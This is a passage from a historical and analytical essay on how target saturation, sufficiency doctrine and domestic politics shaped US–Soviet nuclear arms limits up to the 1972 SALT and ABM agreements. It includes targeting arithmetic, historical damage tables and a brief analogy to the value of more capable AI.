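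The Cuban crisis was probably not the only cause of the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States and had reason to catch up anyway. It authorised the SS-9, the larger of its two main new missiles, in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the smaller SS-11 in March 1963. The crisis may have increased the number of missiles it ordered, or made it harder for Khrushchev and his successors to economise. In February 1965, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the Soviets had resigned themselves to inferiority and would add missiles only steadily, but within five years the Soviets had roughly caught up. The Soviet Union signed the test ban in the same year that it authorised the SS-11, and the fright of the crisis was a reason to do both.

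Other crises produced more weapons or fewer agreements. China's leaders decided to build a bomb in the mid-1950s, soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 over their territory, and the quarrel that followed helped wreck the test-ban talks. Neither Khrushchev's first ultimatum over Berlin, in 1958, nor the confrontation of 1961 led to limits on strategic weapons. If coming close to war were enough to produce arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union should have limited their missiles well before 1972.

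### What a crisis can speed up

After the Cuban crisis, the two governments agreed to the hotline and the test ban. They also supported a 1963 UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit and in 1964 announced cuts in the production of fissile material. Bloomfield and colleagues note that none of these measures seemed to upset the military balance or either side's plans for new weapons. This fits McDonnell's finding, from three other early cases, that nuclear rivals cooperate more easily when neither expects the other to gain an advantage.

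A crisis can speed up this kind of agreement, especially if diplomats already have a text. It gives leaders a reason to take up the agreement personally and to stop attaching it to larger demands. The effect is clear for the hotline but less so for the test ban, which the governments signed seven months after the date Kennedy had proposed before the crisis. Without the crisis, they might have finished the test ban sooner, or they might have argued over an underground moratorium for years.

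The Cuban crisis did not remove the obstacles to limiting missiles. Fifteen months later, Khrushchev still had good reason to fear a nuclear war, but his government rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964, which would have brought in inspectors and preserved the American lead.

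## Saturation of targets

A lead in missiles, like the one the 1964 freeze would have preserved, matters less once the leading country reaches saturation. At that point, further warheads add little damage because existing ones already cover the worthwhile targets. If both countries had reached saturation by 1972, each could have accepted a ceiling without giving up much.

Saturation differs from parity, which means equal forces. Two countries with ten bombs each have parity, but neither can hit more than a few of the other's cities. A country with 5,000 warheads may have saturated its targets even if its enemy has only 50. Saturation also differs from sufficiency, which is a government's decision that it has enough. An analyst can calculate the saturation point from a list of targets and a required level of damage, but a government may stop building long before that point or continue long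 after it.

### Several warheads on one target

Suppose that each warhead aimed at a missile silo has a probability p of destroying it, and that the warheads succeed or fail independently. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.8, one warhead gives an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo, two give 96 percent, three give 99.2 percent and four give 99.84 percent. The second warhead adds 16 percentage points and the fourth adds less than one. Military planners normally aimed two warheads at each silo in case one failed, according to Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*. A planner with a third warhead would usually do better to aim it at another target, if there is one worth hitting.

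Warhead failures are not fully independent. If analysts have marked the silo in the wrong place, or a batch of missiles has the same faulty part, every warhead may fail for the same reason. Extra warheads then help less than the formula suggests, and the probability of destroying the silo levels off below 100 percent.

The number of warheads also depends on how certain the planner wants to be. To destroy the target with probability D takes

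n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

warheads. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, explained the consequences to McNamara, the new defence secretary. The National Security Archive records York's rule of thumb: lowering the required probability from 90 percent to 70 percent would halve the force, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. The formula gives almost exactly these ratios, whatever the value of p. A government can therefore put off saturation, with no change in the enemy at all, by asking for a little more certainty.

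### A country's worth of cities

Attacks on cities also have diminishing returns, because planners would aim the first warheads at the largest cities and later ones at smaller and smaller towns. In the 1960s McNamara's Systems Analysis Office estimated how much of the Soviet Union an American retaliation would destroy. Two of its officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later included the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). McNamara also used the figures in his annual statements to Congress, according to the Office of the Historian.

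| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The share of industry destroyed barely rises after 200 warheads and stops rising after 800. Going from 400 to 1,600 adds one percentage point. The remaining 23 percent of industry was presumably in places too small or scattered to be worth a warhead. The damage levels off because a country has a limited number of factories and cities, and it is far from clear that the value of more capable AI levels off for a similar reason.

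Deaths level off more slowly. Each doubling from 100 to 1,600 warheads adds between 15 and 22 million deaths, but deaths per warhead fall from 370,000 for each of the first hundred to about 17,500 for each of the last four hundred. Whether this counts as saturation depends on whether killing more people achieves anything. McNamara's officials judged that the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroy half the industry would deter an attack, and by that standard 200 to 300 warheads are plenty.

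These figures include only warheads that reach their targets. If a Soviet first strike destroyed half the American force and 80 percent of the surviving warheads got through, the United States would need to start with 1,000 warheads to deliver 400.

The table also leaves out fire, which causes a good deal of the damage. A large nuclear explosion over a city starts many separate fires, which can merge into a firestorm and burn buildings that the blast left standing. American planners mostly counted blast damage and ignored fire. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) links this omission to the excessive size of the war plans. Including fire would raise the early rows of the table more than the later ones, so the curve would flatten sooner.

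Fallout adds few deaths near targets in cities, because people without enough shelter to survive it would mostly have died in the explosion already, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. It adds more deaths elsewhere. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) forecast that a Soviet surprise attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 56 million Americans. Adding cities to the attack raised the figure only to 75 million. Hunger and disease would then have killed many of the survivors, and the table does not include those deaths either. McNamara's office therefore probably overestimated the number of warheads needed to ruin the Soviet Union.

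### The first integrated war plan

American commanders were planning to use far more than 400 warheads. In the 1950s the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands made their own nuclear plans and often aimed at the same places. In November 1958 President Eisenhower heard the results of a study of a hypothetical war in 1961, in which the United States would drop a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He thought there was a "human limit" to the destruction people could endure, and asked for a study of which targets mattered most. That study compared attacks on cities, attacks on military targets and a mixture of the two, and recommended the mixture. Eisenhower approved the recommendation in February 1960, though he was worried about the amount of destruction.

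The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles in one attack. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. A staff led by the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, had put it together in a few months.

If the United States had received early warning of a Soviet attack and struck first with all its forces, it would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If it had retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 targets. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) gives a slightly different total of 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Planners grouped neighbouring airfields, headquarters and factories into "target islands", so one aim point could cover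 several installations.

The alert force alone would have hit 199 Soviet cities and killed or injured 37 percent of the population, according to *335 Million Dead* (2019). The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw some of the Navy's files before the government reclassified them, reported an estimate of 285 million deaths from the full attack.

Most of the excess came from the damage requirements. Censors have removed parts of these, but the National Security Archive infers that planners had to achieve a 90 percent probability of severely damaging nuclear forces, and the same probability of destroying half the industrial floor space in urban targets. They also had to give the necessary weapons at least a 75 percent chance of reaching each target area. In practice they averaged 85 percent, and for 202 aim points they reached 97 percent. If a single bomber or missile has a 75 percent chance of getting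 through, the chance that at least one will get through is 94 percent with two and 98 percent with three, so reaching 97 percent means sending three.

McNamara asked the planners how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They said three, each of 80 kilotons. The United States had destroyed Nagasaki with one 22-kiloton bomb.

### Objections from the Navy and the White House

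The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Arleigh Burke, had asked in 1959 for a study of "how much is enough". He now complained that the target list was too long and the required certainty too high. Planners ignored fire and radiation, and they counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage, even though, as Burke pointed out, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, worried that fallout from so many weapons would endanger his own troops and friendly countries. The Army's chief of staff, George Decker, objected that the planners had started from the weapons available without asking what the attack was supposed to achieve.

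The Navy had an interest in this argument. Its new Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to destroy hardened military targets but could easily hit cities, so a shorter list with fewer military targets would have suited it. Burke also thought the Air Force was trying to take over all the nuclear forces, and compared its methods to those of the Communists.

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, had no military service's interests to protect. He visited the planners in November 1960 with a letter from the president ordering them to cooperate. Kistiakowsky thought SIOP-62 was the best plan anyone could expect in the circumstances and should go into effect. But he doubted the damage requirements, which he thought might be creating a false need for more weapons. He saw little sense in assigning five weapons to a military target in a retaliatory attack, perhaps because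 the bombers or missiles there might already have left. Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's findings "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

A Pentagon agency checked the damage that the alert force would do to industrial areas and concluded that the damage met the official requirement without greatly exceeding it. If the agency was right, the planners were doing what their superiors had asked, and the fault was in the requirement.

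The historian David Rosenberg reconstructed much of this in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). According to the National Security Archive's summary, intelligence officers kept finding targets, the Air Force used the longer list to ask for more weapons, and the other services were too weak to stop it. Rosenberg concluded that Eisenhower had come to see the plan as possibly "an engine generating escalating force requirements". Euronews' *US Cold War nuclear target list released* (2015) reports that an American target list from the 1950s already included 1,100 airfields and 1,200 towns and cities. Each town was a reason to ask for another bomb, even though McNamara's table suggests that most of them hardly mattered to the outcome.

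When planners have spare weapons, they can lengthen the target list or demand more certainty of destroying each target, and then they no longer have any to spare. This is a serious problem for the idea that saturation leads to restraint. People in the Pentagon had noticed the waste by March 1958, when TIME's *DEFENSE* (1958) reported that "overkill" was becoming a common word there. But a later war plan, SIOP-63, still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, even though it gave the president more options.

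### When the targets are weapons

Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons, such as missile silos, so its target list grows with the enemy's arsenal. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, treats the list of cities as roughly constant and counterforce targets as something the other side can change at any time.

The two lists can require very different numbers of warheads. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) simulated attacks on Russia with the weapons the United States had at the time. In the simulations, between 150 and 192 warheads aimed at cities caused more than 50 million deaths and injuries. An attack on Russia's nuclear forces took about 1,300 warheads, even though the Russian arsenal had already shrunk.

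If both sides pursue counterforce, their buildup may have no stopping point. Suppose that each of two governments wants 400 warheads for the other's cities and two more for each of the other's missiles, and that every missile carries one warhead. If both start with 400, each now wants 1,200. Once both have 1,200, each wants 2,800, and then 6,000. No pair of arsenals, however large, would satisfy both governments.

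MIRVs reduce the number of targets. With three warheads on each missile, the same number of warheads needs fewer missiles, so each side has fewer missiles to hit and both governments could stop at 1,200 warheads. Missiles on submarines at sea aren't targets either, because the other side can't find them. But MIRVs also make a first strike more tempting.

The enemy can also make its existing targets harder to destroy. Leitenberg gives the example of an American missile that works well against a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch and probably fails against one built for 2,000. If stronger silos cut p from 0.8 to 0.4, two warheads give only a 64 percent chance of success, and getting back to 96 percent takes seven. Some of those seven might fail, because the first explosions can wreck the warheads that follow, which is called fratricide. Destroying bombers can take even more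 weapons. Scientific American assumed that an attacker would use one large warhead on an airbase and about 15 more in the air around it, presumably to catch aircraft that had just taken off.

Satellites made the list of targets longer. In the autumn of 1960, American planners could not aim at Soviet intercontinental missiles because they didn't know where the missiles were. Satellite photographs soon gave planners the locations, and later helped to verify a limit on silos.

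A counterforce planner also has a reason to care about the last few enemy missiles. The first hundred warheads to reach a country do most of the damage, so destroying 1,200 out of 1,600 before launch saves very little. If American industry was about as concentrated as Soviet industry, doing so would reduce American industrial losses from 77 percent to 76. Nearly all the benefit comes from stopping the last few hundred warheads, which are the hardest to find and hit. A government might therefore keep building forever in the hope of destroying them all, or it might decide that the attempt is hopeless.

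McNamara came close to the second conclusion. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he told President Johnson that no American force of any size could come near to protecting the population, even if it struck first. Each addition to the damage-limiting forces would achieve less than the last, and the Soviets could offset it for substantially less money.

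### Testing saturation against the two build-ups

Saturation alone did not produce restraint. The United States kept building warheads after it could already destroy the Soviet Union's cities. In 1962, ten years before the first SALT agreement, it had more than 6,000 strategic warheads. Even if only one in ten had arrived, that would have been 600, and by that number each additional warhead would have added little to the damage to Soviet industry.

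The fall in the American stockpile after 1967 doesn't show much either. Strategic warheads were still increasing, and most of the weapons that disappeared had little to do with how many Soviet cities the United States could destroy.

Diminishing returns did affect the number of missiles. The armed services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces over the five years from 1967, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He kept the Minuteman, the main land-based missile, at 1,000, although his staff expected hardened Soviet missile launchers to increase from about 200 in 1966 to between 630 and 900 in 1971. Strict counterforce planning would have called for many more American missiles. In a talk published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rosenberg treats 1960 as the dividing line in American efforts to constrain nuclear weapons, and McNamara's budgets are consistent with that.

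The restraint did not extend to warheads. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended putting MIRVs on 400 of the Minutemen and new MIRVed missiles on 31 submarines. McNamara wanted the submarine missiles largely as insurance against a Soviet missile defence. A defence reduces the number of warheads that arrive, so a country that had enough to saturate its targets may no longer have enough.

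The timing fits the saturation explanation better if both countries had to reach saturation. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only about 300 strategic warheads, and an American first strike might have destroyed many of them. By October 1967 it had 1,000. McNamara's memorandum forecast that in 1971 the Soviets could kill 28 percent of Americans even if the United States struck first. That was more than the share of Soviets he thought the United States had to be able to kill to deter Moscow. So the Soviet Union was probably approaching saturation of American cities in the years just before SALT. But it was also catching up in missiles then, so we can't tell from the dates whether saturation or parity mattered more.

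The Soviet stockpile tripled between 1972 and 1986, although the number of American cities to target did not grow. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts a large increase in the number of warheads on intercontinental missiles at the centre of the Soviet programme, and describes the American build-up that began in the late 1970s as largely a reaction to it. Counterforce targeting explains part of the Soviet growth. Aiming two warheads at each of about 1,050 American silos would take 2,100, and Leitenberg reports that the Soviets had enough accurate warheads to do this. But by the mid-1980s they had more than 6,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles. They also had targets in Europe and China and would have wanted a reserve, but it is still hard to think of enough worthwhile targets for that many warheads.

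The American record also counts against the counterforce objection. Saturating Soviet cities had not been enough to bring about a limit in the early 1960s. When Nixon signed SALT in 1972, the United States did not have enough accurate land-based warheads to aim two at every Soviet silo, and Leitenberg writes that this was still so in the 1980s. It therefore accepted a ceiling on launchers without having saturated the counterforce targets.

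Saturation therefore reduced what a country gave up by limiting its arsenal, but it did not cause countries to accept limits. Halving a force of 200 deliverable warheads reduces the share of industry a country can destroy from 72 percent to 59 percent, while halving a force of 1,600 does not reduce it at all.

By freezing the number of launchers, SALT in turn stopped the growth in the number of silos that each side's counterforce planners had to target. Both governments spent the next decade adding MIRVs that could be aimed at those silos.

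## Sufficiency and the 1972 limits

A government with more warheads than worthwhile targets can keep building them. To stop, it has to decide that its force is enough, and keep to that decision when its generals ask for more and its rival catches up. The United States decided in the mid-1960s that it had enough missiles, so sufficiency may well explain why a ceiling became acceptable in 1972. But the number of warheads on American missiles rose about fourfold during the 1970s.

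### Assured destruction as a budget rule

Eisenhower had doubts about ever larger requirements but never set a ceiling. In 1956 his Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, argued for "sufficiency", on the grounds that beyond a certain point neither side could escape catastrophe by having more bombers than the other. Eisenhower let the first integrated war plan go ahead anyway, and the American stockpile kept growing.

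Robert McNamara put a number on "enough". Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its first strike. With his staff's standard of a fifth to a quarter of the population and half the industry, a request for more missiles became a sum:

1. Assume that the Soviet Union attacks first, with a somewhat larger force than intelligence predicts.
2. Count the American weapons that survive, and subtract those likely to fail or be shot down.
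3. Work out the damage that the rest would do. If it is well above the standard, refuse the request.

By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. If a Soviet attack had destroyed half of these 1,710 missiles and 80 percent of the rest had worked, 684 would have reached their targets. Two or three hundred one-megaton warheads would have met McNamara's standard. Many American warheads were smaller than a megaton, but the margin was wide even without the bombers. The United States stayed at 1,710 missile launchers until SALT.

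The rule partly justified a number that politics had already produced. By a well-known account, Kennedy's staff argued in 1961 that about 400 land-based missiles would be enough. McNamara did not disagree, but said that 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress. According to Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, McNamara also hoped the doctrine would persuade the Soviets that continuing the arms race was futile. The rule guided weapons purchases rather than targeting, and the war plans still aimed many warheads at Soviet forces.

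### Nixon's word

Nixon promised in 1968 to restore American superiority. A week after his inauguration, a reporter asked what superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other. Nixon (1969) replied in *The President's News Conference* that "sufficiency" was a better term than superiority or parity. He said parity might let each side believe it could win a war, and superiority would push the weaker side to build more.

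"Sufficiency" was also a convenient word. Michael Krepon points out in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that the Soviets would not negotiate on the basis of American superiority, while American hawks would be furious if Nixon abandoned it. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, called sufficiency "a good word to use in a speech" and said it meant nothing beyond that.

Officials did define it, though. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) told departments to plan for four conditions:

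- Enough American forces would survive to deter an all-out surprise attack.
- The Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
- The Soviet Union could not cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer.
- American defences could limit the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch.

The first condition is close to assured destruction. The third is quite different because it compares the damage each country could do to the other. Suppose each could kill 30 percent of the other's population, and the Soviets then built enough weapons to kill 45 percent. The American force could still do everything it could before, but it would no longer be sufficient. Sufficiency therefore partly meant parity.

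In a later report to Congress, which the University of Groningen's *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency* reproduces, Nixon said that small numerical advantages had "little military relevance" and that seeking large ones would be pointless because the other side would match them. But he refused to base American forces on a fixed capacity to kill. He said sufficiency also had a political meaning, which was having enough forces that nobody could coerce the United States or its allies, but nobody can calculate a ceiling on forces from that standard.

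### What changed in Moscow

In December 1966 President Johnson's government proposed talks on freezing both offensive missiles and missile defences. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, agreed in principle in February 1967, but negotiations did not start. When Johnson pressed him at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that the Politburo had not authorised Kosygin to bargain and that Soviet leaders wanted parity before they negotiated. In June 1968 Kosygin wrote that his government was ready to exchange views "more concretely".

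The numbers fit this explanation. In late 1966 McNamara expected the Soviets to have at most about 550 land-based launchers by mid-1968. They built much faster than that, and Time's *Nixon's World* gives them 1,440 to the Americans' 1,054 by the time of Nixon's report.

Soviet leaders probably wanted recognition as well as security. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that they hoped to convert their growing power into diplomatic standing. In May 1969 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked whether the United States would insist on superiority or accept parity. Nixon's change of wording may therefore have mattered to Soviet leaders.

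The Soviets also came to worry about American missile defences. In 1967 they had shown little interest in limiting defences. In April 1970, after Johnson and Nixon had each announced a defensive system, they accepted a low limit almost at once, and they spent the next year pressing for a treaty on defences alone. Kieninger thinks they wanted to avoid a costly race in missile defence, where American computers and electronics were better.

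None of this shows that Soviet leaders ever decided their force was enough, and Soviet documents on the question are scarce. By the time they agreed not to start any more silos, they had passed the American total, and they kept adding warheads for another fourteen years.

### The terms of 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no expiry date. It allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site and 100 interceptors each.

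Two hundred interceptors could do very little against a nuclear attack. Two American submarines with the new Poseidon missile carried about 320 warheads between them, more than the interceptors could have destroyed even if none had missed.

The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years while the two sides negotiated something better. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it "essentially a holding action". The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), contains no figure for land-based missiles. It bars both sides from starting to build fixed launchers after 1 July 1972 but lets them finish those under construction. The usual figures, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, come from counting the launchers each side had built or begun. The Soviet negotiators supplied no count, so the Soviet figure is an American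 count, which Kieninger gives as 1,607.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, built or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed if older launchers go | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |
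| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by scrapping an equal number of launchers on older submarines or in silos dating from before 1964. The Americans could reach 710 by giving up their 54 Titan missiles.

The Soviet Union could therefore have 2,358 launchers to the Americans' 1,710. The Americans had about three times as many heavy bombers and a large lead in warheads, and they were not planning to add launchers. The Soviets still thought the bargain unfair to them. They declared that British and French submarines should count towards the Western total, and that the Soviet Union could build more submarines if America's allies did. The American delegation rejected this twice.

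The negotiators left other matters open too:

- Neither side could turn a silo for a light missile into one for a heavy missile, but the Soviets would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind anyone else.
- Silos could grow by 10 to 15 percent. Widening a silo by 15 percent gives it about a third more volume. The Soviets later replaced many of their SS-11s with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads.
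- The Americans dropped their demand for a ban on mobile land-based missiles, and said only that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

The American delegation also warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller limit on offensive weapons followed within five years. None followed in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

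### Several warheads on one missile

The largest gap in the Interim Agreement was that it did not limit MIRVs. An earlier design, the MRV, scattered two or three warheads around a single target. A MIRVed missile carries a small manoeuvring platform called a bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus points itself, releases a warhead, changes its speed and direction slightly, and releases the next one towards a different target.

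MIRVs were hard to defend against. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon in 1969 that one large American interceptor would destroy all three warheads of a Soviet MRV, because they travelled close together. A single interceptor could not do the same to American MIRVs.

They also made a limit on launchers much less of a limit. With one warhead on each missile, 1,710 American missiles carried 1,710 warheads. By the late 1970s the Air Force had put three warheads on each of 550 Minutemen, and the Navy had put about ten on each of 496 Poseidons. The remaining 664 missiles still counted as one warhead each. The total was therefore

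(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 = 7,274,

without one additional launcher.

By Pentagon counts, which include bomber weapons, the American strategic total rose from 5,700 warheads in mid-1972 to roughly 8,500 in 1977, when the Interim Agreement was due to expire. The Soviet total rose from 2,500 to about 4,000 over the same period. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, used the American warhead lead, which he put at 5,900 to 3,700, to reassure Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig's Soviet figure is well above the Pentagon's, perhaps because he included missiles that the Soviets had not yet finished.

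MIRVs on land-based missiles also undermined the stability that arms control theorists wanted. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses two missiles to destroy one. With eight warheads per missile, it uses one missile to destroy four. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of 400 large SS-9s, enough to aim three at every American silo.

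### How the MIRV ban slipped away

Any MIRV ban had to come early, because testing is the only part of the programme that outsiders can easily see. American intelligence concluded in July 1968 that it could detect Soviet flight tests but could not tell a deployed MIRVed missile from an ordinary one. Once a country had tested the system thoroughly, verifying a ban would have required inspectors to look under the nose cones.

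Johnson had authorised the American MIRV programme by January 1965. The State Department suggested a ban on testing new weapons two years later, and the Joint Chiefs insisted on inspectors. The Chiefs approved a negotiating position for SALT only after the first MIRV test flight on 16 August 1968. A few days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not start the talks. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on SALT, believes that Johnson and his secretary of state would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

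Nixon took office before the MIRV tests were finished. In spring 1969 Senator Edward Brooke asked him to propose a moratorium on testing. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency and chief SALT negotiator, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. Even Melvin Laird, Nixon's hawkish defence secretary, briefly accepted that a MIRV ban was in the American interest.

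Nixon discussed the idea with his advisers that June. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he called Smith's proposal "a gimmick" and asked Wheeler whether stopping tests for a year would bother him. "Yes sir, it would," Wheeler replied. The Air Force had flown the MIRVed Minuteman only seven times, with 21 more flights planned over the next year.

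When exploratory talks began in Helsinki that November, Nixon did not let Smith raise MIRVs or sound out the Soviets about them. The Soviets did not raise them either. Smith guessed they were waiting for Congress to force the Americans to do so.

In April 1970, under pressure from the Senate, the United States proposed a ban on independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). It would have covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, without inspectors. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The American terms would have let the United States stockpile a system it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviets could not have tested theirs at all. The Soviet terms would have given the Soviets time to catch up on testing while the Americans kept their finished system off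 their missiles.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their proposal to fail, and the evidence is fairly good. Both men knew that the Soviets rejected inspectors, and both Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee under John McCloy thought that American intelligence could verify a ban without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon that the proposal exposed the government to the charge of being unreasonable. But some of the worries about cheating were probably sincere. Wheeler suggested that a country could hide MIRV tests by flying them on shorter-range missiles, and Laird turned against a ban after deciding that the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet missile defences.

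The Americans completed the main tests that summer and began putting MIRVs in silos the same year. By then, a ban on tests alone would have preserved the American lead, so the Soviets had no reason to accept one. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked about banning missile defences completely, which would have removed the main argument for MIRVs. Smith wanted to make a formal offer, but Nixon refused.

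The Soviets began testing their own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them the following year. Kissinger now saw the problem, saying that equally good MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". In May 1973 he proposed a freeze that would have left the Americans with MIRVs on land and the Soviets without them. Brezhnev rejected it, and Kissinger privately called the American position embarrassingly cynical. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, well above what either country had deployed.

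It is uncertain whether the Soviets would have accepted a MIRV ban in 1969, and Nixon never let his negotiators find out. The Soviet proposal of 1970 would have allowed testing, and a country that is behind in a technology has good reason to want to learn it before agreeing to a ban.

### Enough launchers but not enough warheads

If the United States had decided its forces were sufficient, it is hard to see why it needed thousands more warheads. Nixon asked much the same question at the June 1969 meeting that led to the four criteria. "Forget payload; enough is enough," he said. He asked whether MIRVs mattered because they could hit additional targets, and Wheeler answered that targets were the reason.

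The public justification for MIRVs was that they could get past a Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty limited that defence to 200 interceptors, but the American MIRV programme carried on. The government had therefore decided that it had enough launchers, but not that it had enough warheads. Nixon had told the Joint Chiefs in August 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves." The decision on launchers was easy partly because planners, who were still aiming at Soviet weapons, could get the warheads they wanted without more silos.

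Other new weapons also helped win domestic support for the agreement. Laird made them a condition of his support, and the government continued with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for a new land-based missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which is critical of arms control, notes that Nixon's government presented SALT as good for American security only if key modernisation programmes went ahead. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken introduces Brendan Green's broader argument in *The Revolution that Failed* as a challenge to the theory that mutual assured destruction should have ended nuclear competition.

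Sufficiency explains only one part of the 1972 agreements, which is why the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. It had stopped building them five years earlier and could still do enormous damage with those it had. A ceiling on something a government has already stopped building does it little harm beyond the embarrassment. Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary who handled relations with Congress, predicted in May 1972 that most Americans would ask why the United States had no missile-building programme if it needed one.

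### Missile defence, competition and détente

James Cameron gives much more weight to missile defence and Congress. The Carnegie Endowment describes his book *The Double Game* as an account of how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with what the public demanded. Johnson did not want an expensive race to build missile defences during the Vietnam War, but he feared that conservatives would punish him if he gave them up unilaterally. After the Glassboro summit, he ordered a limited system called Sentinel.

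Nixon wanted missile defences. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he acknowledged the strong controversy over Sentinel and announced that he would modify it. The modified system, Safeguard, was to have twelve sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors. By then, opposition to the Vietnam War had spread to military spending generally, and critics called Safeguard expensive and unworkable. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

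That vote changed the minds of Safeguard's supporters. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, while the Soviets could build as many as they liked. A strict limit on both countries now looked like the best way to hold the Soviets to the number of sites Congress would fund.

Congress also affected the limits on offensive missiles. Cameron writes that Nixon needed an agreement to stop the Soviet build-up because he could not count on Congress for the money to match it. By late 1970 he had made little progress on Vietnam or China, and he wanted a success somewhere. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced the basic bargain, in which the Soviets would get a treaty on defences and the Americans would get "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

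In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), Maurer argues that a central American aim was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. That aim explains the gaps in the Interim Agreement better than sufficiency does. The agreement capped launchers, which the Soviets were building and the Americans were not, but did not limit MIRVs or bombers. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage".

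The ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way, because missile defence was another American strength. Maurer answers that Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a pause until Congress was willing to spend more. In 1971 they demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. They then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviets would keep only the Moscow system. Nixon thought the Soviets would accept only equality. But the Pentagon did get a site to practise on, permission to continue testing and research, and a withdrawal clause. The State Department and Smith's agency had preferred a complete ban, partly because it would have been easier to check.

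Competition may describe American officials' aims better than the results. Within a few years the Soviets were adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. Kieninger calls the decision to keep MIRVs self-defeating for this reason.

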